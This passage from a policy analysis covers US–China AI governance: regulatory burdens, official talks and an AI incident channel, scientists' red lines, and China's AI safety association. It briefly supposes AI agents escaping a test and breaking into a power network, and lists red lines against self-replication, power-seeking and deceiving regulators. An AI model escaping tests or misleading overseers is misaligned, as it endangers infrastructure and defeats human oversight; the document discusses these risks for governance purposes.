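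ITIF offers evidence that regulation burdens American companies more than Chinese ones. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the Act required. By ITIF's count, the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024. ITIF also cites American companies' 83% share of GDPR fines. It says that China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home and are expanding where American companies face the heaviest rules.

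These figures show that regulation burdens companies, but they are weak evidence of the burden of safety rules because they mostly come from competition and privacy law. None of the 590,000 hours went into testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. ITIF also cites the AI Act's maximum fine of 7% of worldwide revenue, but the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. Its evidence of Chinese expansion is the surge in chatbot traffic after DeepSeek released R1, and much of that surge had faded by August 2025.

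Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before launching a public chatbot, which American federal law does not require, so the claim that they face no comparable burden at home is also too strong. *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* (Yu, March 2024) tested four Chinese chatbots and found that content controls had not stifled their ability to answer open-ended questions. On subjects that did not trigger censorship, the best were close behind ChatGPT. Chinese models have improved greatly since then under the same basic rules. The laboratories might have advanced faster without regulation, but a demanding test before launch is compatible with rapid progress.

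The closer race gives the objection some force. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. European AI law can have contributed little to this narrowing, because the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. But the same delay takes up a larger share of a smaller lead. If Anthropic's two-month postponement delayed its next model's release by the same amount, it could use up 29% to 50% of a four-to-seven-month lead.

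An American company might reasonably accept that disadvantage once, but accepting it with every new model would be harder to justify. The computing for a short test before release takes only hours or days, while training takes months. The objection is therefore stronger against long, repeated pauses by one side than against the dangerous-capability tests and published results that outsiders most often ask of Chinese laboratories.

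Uneven enforcement is a separate problem. The AI Act already applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so the Commission could reduce the imbalance by pursuing those with European offices and revenue as firmly as it pursues American companies. Even if leaving American laboratories unregulated kept Chinese ones behind, that might not be useful. If Singer and Sheehan are right, China would relax its own controls when it felt it was losing, and its laboratories would have one less reason to be careful.

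## Talks between governments and between scientists

Beijing can order a Chinese laboratory to run a test or delay a release, which no foreign government can do. This gives foreign governments a reason to negotiate with Beijing and foreign scientists a reason to work with the Chinese colleagues who advise it. Both kinds of talks have been under way since 2023.

In official talks, governments first agree on something, such as which incidents they will report to each other. A Chinese ministry or regulator then turns the agreement into an instruction, which the laboratories follow because the regulator can suspend their services. This fails if the agreement is too vague to turn into an instruction, or if no Chinese body is responsible for issuing one.

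In scientific talks, researchers from several countries agree on a concept or a test. Some of the Chinese participants advise the state, sit on standards committees or run testing laboratories, so they can put the idea into Chinese documents that companies read. These talks can continue while the governments are quarrelling, but nobody has to adopt the result.

### The official record

| Meeting | What came out of it | What stayed open |
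|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU recognise a risk of catastrophic harm | Any duty for governments or companies |
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official US–China talks on AI | A joint statement; a second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Civilian AI models |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for new talks on AI | Date, level and agenda |
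| New York and Washington, September 2026 | First round of a new dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi calls for coordination on AI risks | Any published joint text on AI |

At Bletchley Park in England, the governments, including China's, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that the developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The next day a smaller group, including the United States and the EU, agreed that governments should work with companies to test models before release. China stayed out of this second agreement, which would have mattered most to its laboratories.

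Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither side announced anything that a regulator could have passed on to a company.

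The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima was more specific. Both governments published the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. It concerns military command and does not affect how a company tests a chatbot, but it shows that the two countries can agree in writing to a definite limit on AI.

Talks resumed under Donald Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round after the Beijing summit in May. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says that the leaders discussed the idea then but did not formalise it. Formal talks began only in September.

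On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed a first AI dialogue and said it was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

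The trade track involves the Commerce Ministry, which drafted the proposed export rules for large models and met several laboratories that summer. If the talks produced a safety condition, the ministry could influence the laboratories by attaching it to export licences. But AI safety now shares an agenda with tariffs and chips, and a dispute over either could interrupt the safety talks.

### Where the two governments' accounts differ

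At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 26 September, both governments announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said it was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

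The difference in names goes back to a disputed White House claim, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials still say "AI".

The governments disagree more seriously about where rules should come from. Two days after the summit, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 16 November, another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine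 other countries. She said governments should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, Yicai reports.

Around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he told the summit that people had to watch the technology and be careful. A two-way channel for warnings fits both governments' positions, because it needs neither a United Nations treaty nor a global regulator.

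American officials also gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they should "harbour no illusions" about their differences, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, since Bessent was describing what he expected and Rubio was describing the talks so far.

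Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general and set no limits on military systems.

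Bessent may have described a real conversation, but outsiders have only his account of it. An understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI would go further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Bessent's expectation about pre-release testing matters more for the laboratories, but the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention it.

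### Whether the November dialogue took place

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by or in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News, later gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were going ahead under the trade consultations, but named no source. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the round as due that month.

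No known report up to 4 December confirms that the two governments held an AI meeting on 27 November. This is weak evidence that they did not, because news of their other recent meetings was also slow to appear. They held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it six days later (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a Chinese spokesman described the meeting on 13 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). After a similar delay, news of the AI meeting might not have appeared by early December.

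A later postponement or a quiet meeting would both fit what is known. The planned agenda is clearer. After the September summit *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They said time had been so short in September that the two sides would leave specific questions to November. The account listed three possible subjects:

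- how to classify and grade AI risks, including which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to;
- how to place AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

Bessent's agenda also covers incidents. It adds testing models before release, though one could hardly grade risks without some form of testing. Abiri also argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

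### How the incident channel could reach a laboratory

The channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but neither government has published the channel's rules. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in written comments to the news agency AFP whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side.

Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break out of a test and enter the network of a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that neither government could easily assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Chinese law requires the power company to tell its government within one hour, so Beijing could call Washington the same day and ask what had happened.

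The American official who answered might know nothing, because the laboratory might not have noticed yet and California's 15-day rule requires it to report to the state, not to the federal government. The official could still say that the government had not ordered an attack and would find out more. That might be enough to prevent retaliation, but the exchange would be a poor way to learn what the model had done.

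A diplomatic channel could change company practice because each government would need quick reports from its own laboratories to give useful answers. If the two governments put harmless escapes from test environments on a common list, for instance, Beijing would have a reason to close the gap in its reporting rules for such near misses.

Previous hotlines give some reason for doubt, because calls went unanswered in two crises. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

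Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks the channel could still be useful because it only requires both sides to recognise a shared weakness. He wants named contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures, so that the governments can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. They would have most reason to use the channel when an accident looked like an attack, because silence would be dangerous for both.

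### Joint statements and reports by scientists

Scientists have produced more detailed texts than the governments. Three projects have involved prominent researchers from China and the West.

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises research on malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider risks to society, and by design makes no policy recommendations. It can give officials in Beijing and Washington the same account of the evidence, but it places no obligations on laboratories.

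The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, lists research priorities from a meeting held that April. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other American companies attended, as did academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once in use. It also identifies subjects, such as ways to verify claims about a model, on which rivals could share results because each would benefit if the other's systems were safer.

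The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, come closest to proposing rules. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, helped to convene them with Bengio and others. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants named five red lines. An AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
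- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

At the next meeting, in Venice that September, participants proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception by AI models and asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

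### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the Chinese participants in these projects also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but its Chinese name means "network". Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

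Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, give the fullest account of the China AI Safety and Development Association. They found that it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and that its official address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. They concluded that the Chinese authorities had designed it mainly as a voice in international discussions, and that it could not yet do much research or testing. In 2024 the Communist Party had called for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers had expected a body that would test frontier models at home.

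On this evidence the association looked like a showcase in October 2025, although two of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, do test models. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, to test for frontier risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that Chinese and Western testers were converging on the same risks and methods. This is a clear case of a Chinese institution adopting a foreign practice, but the software was available online, so getting it did not require a conference.

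The association's leaders also have connections that a new institute would take years to build. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Zhou Bowen heads the official standards group on AI safety. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed government backing.

The association's influence on companies is harder to judge. Elmgren and colleagues report that it presented a slightly expanded version of the industry's 2024 safety commitments in July 2025, and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader disputes this in a comment below the article, saying that the second document was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first commitments. The reader links to a CAICT page,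 but an online comment is not a strong source, so DeepSeek's reported absence is little evidence for or against the association's influence.

American policy has also made exchange harder. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. Scientists may still talk to a listed institution, but Elmgren and colleagues point out that the limits on such talks are unclear for a technical subject like AI. A cautious lawyer at an American university could easily advise against a joint test.

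### Following a warning threshold to DeepSeek

The early-warning threshold is a good concept to trace because the term is unusual and some of the same people appear at several stages.

1. In September 2024 the scientists proposed it in Venice.
2. In February 2025 CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Yao is one of the association's leaders.
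3. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, and Concordia AI published their framework, in which the yellow line has the same function.
4. In December 2026 DeepSeek published its release policy, which refers to the red-line categories in that framework.

The first three steps are convincing because the wording is close, the order fits, and the Shanghai laboratory helped host the scientists' meeting in July 2025. But the idea may also have come from Western companies, which had published frameworks with thresholds since 2023. The scientists in Venice said they were building on those frameworks. The dialogues probably passed on an existing idea and gave it respectable Chinese backers.

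DeepSeek kept the scientists' red lines and their concern about models that copy or improve themselves, but press accounts of its policy mention no yellow line, the threshold for spotting these dangers early. The policy's three levels rank a model against its rivals, so they do not serve that purpose.

The evidence that these talks influenced official standards is weaker. TC260's Framework 3.0 calls for early warning of loss of control, but Chinese officials also use "early warning" for floods and epidemics, so the phrase could easily have come from elsewhere.

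### Objections to relying on talks

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments agreed. Lim and Kok noted that the private sector had no part in the proposed alert system. This is a serious gap, because the laboratories hold the logs and are the first to know when a model misbehaves. Beijing can partly make up for this by instructing Chinese companies after a meeting. Washington would find that harder, because many of American companies' safety measures are voluntary.

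The present arrangements include no verification, so if the governments exchange testing practices, neither can check that the other's laboratories use them. This matters less for a channel for reporting incidents, which is useful even between enemies, than for a promise to hold back a dangerous model, which would put the side that kept it at a disadvantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

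Governments can also use talks to delay action. Each meeting since May 2026 has ended with a promise to discuss the details at a later one, while the laboratories have released several new models. Either government could cite the talks to critics who ask why it has not acted. But there is little evidence that the talks have held up safety rules in China, where TC260 published Framework 3.0 in the same month as the first dialogue. Former American officials see a benefit even in talks that settle nothing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that Washington can learn from such talks where Chinese AI is going and what has failed.

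The main reply to all three objections is that the two countries first need a shared vocabulary for risk, as Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argues. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that later cooperation is impossible without a common definition of "major risk". An official who receives a warning of "loss of control" needs to know whether it means a chatbot that ignored an instruction or an agent that broke into a bank.

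The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Scientists agreed on red lines in 2024, and Chinese and European documents now name much the same dangers, so the wording is largely available. The governments have yet to decide which events oblige them to call each other and how soon, which they could do in a list of a few pages. An early opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. The trade truce on which their wider talks depend runs until 10 January 2027.
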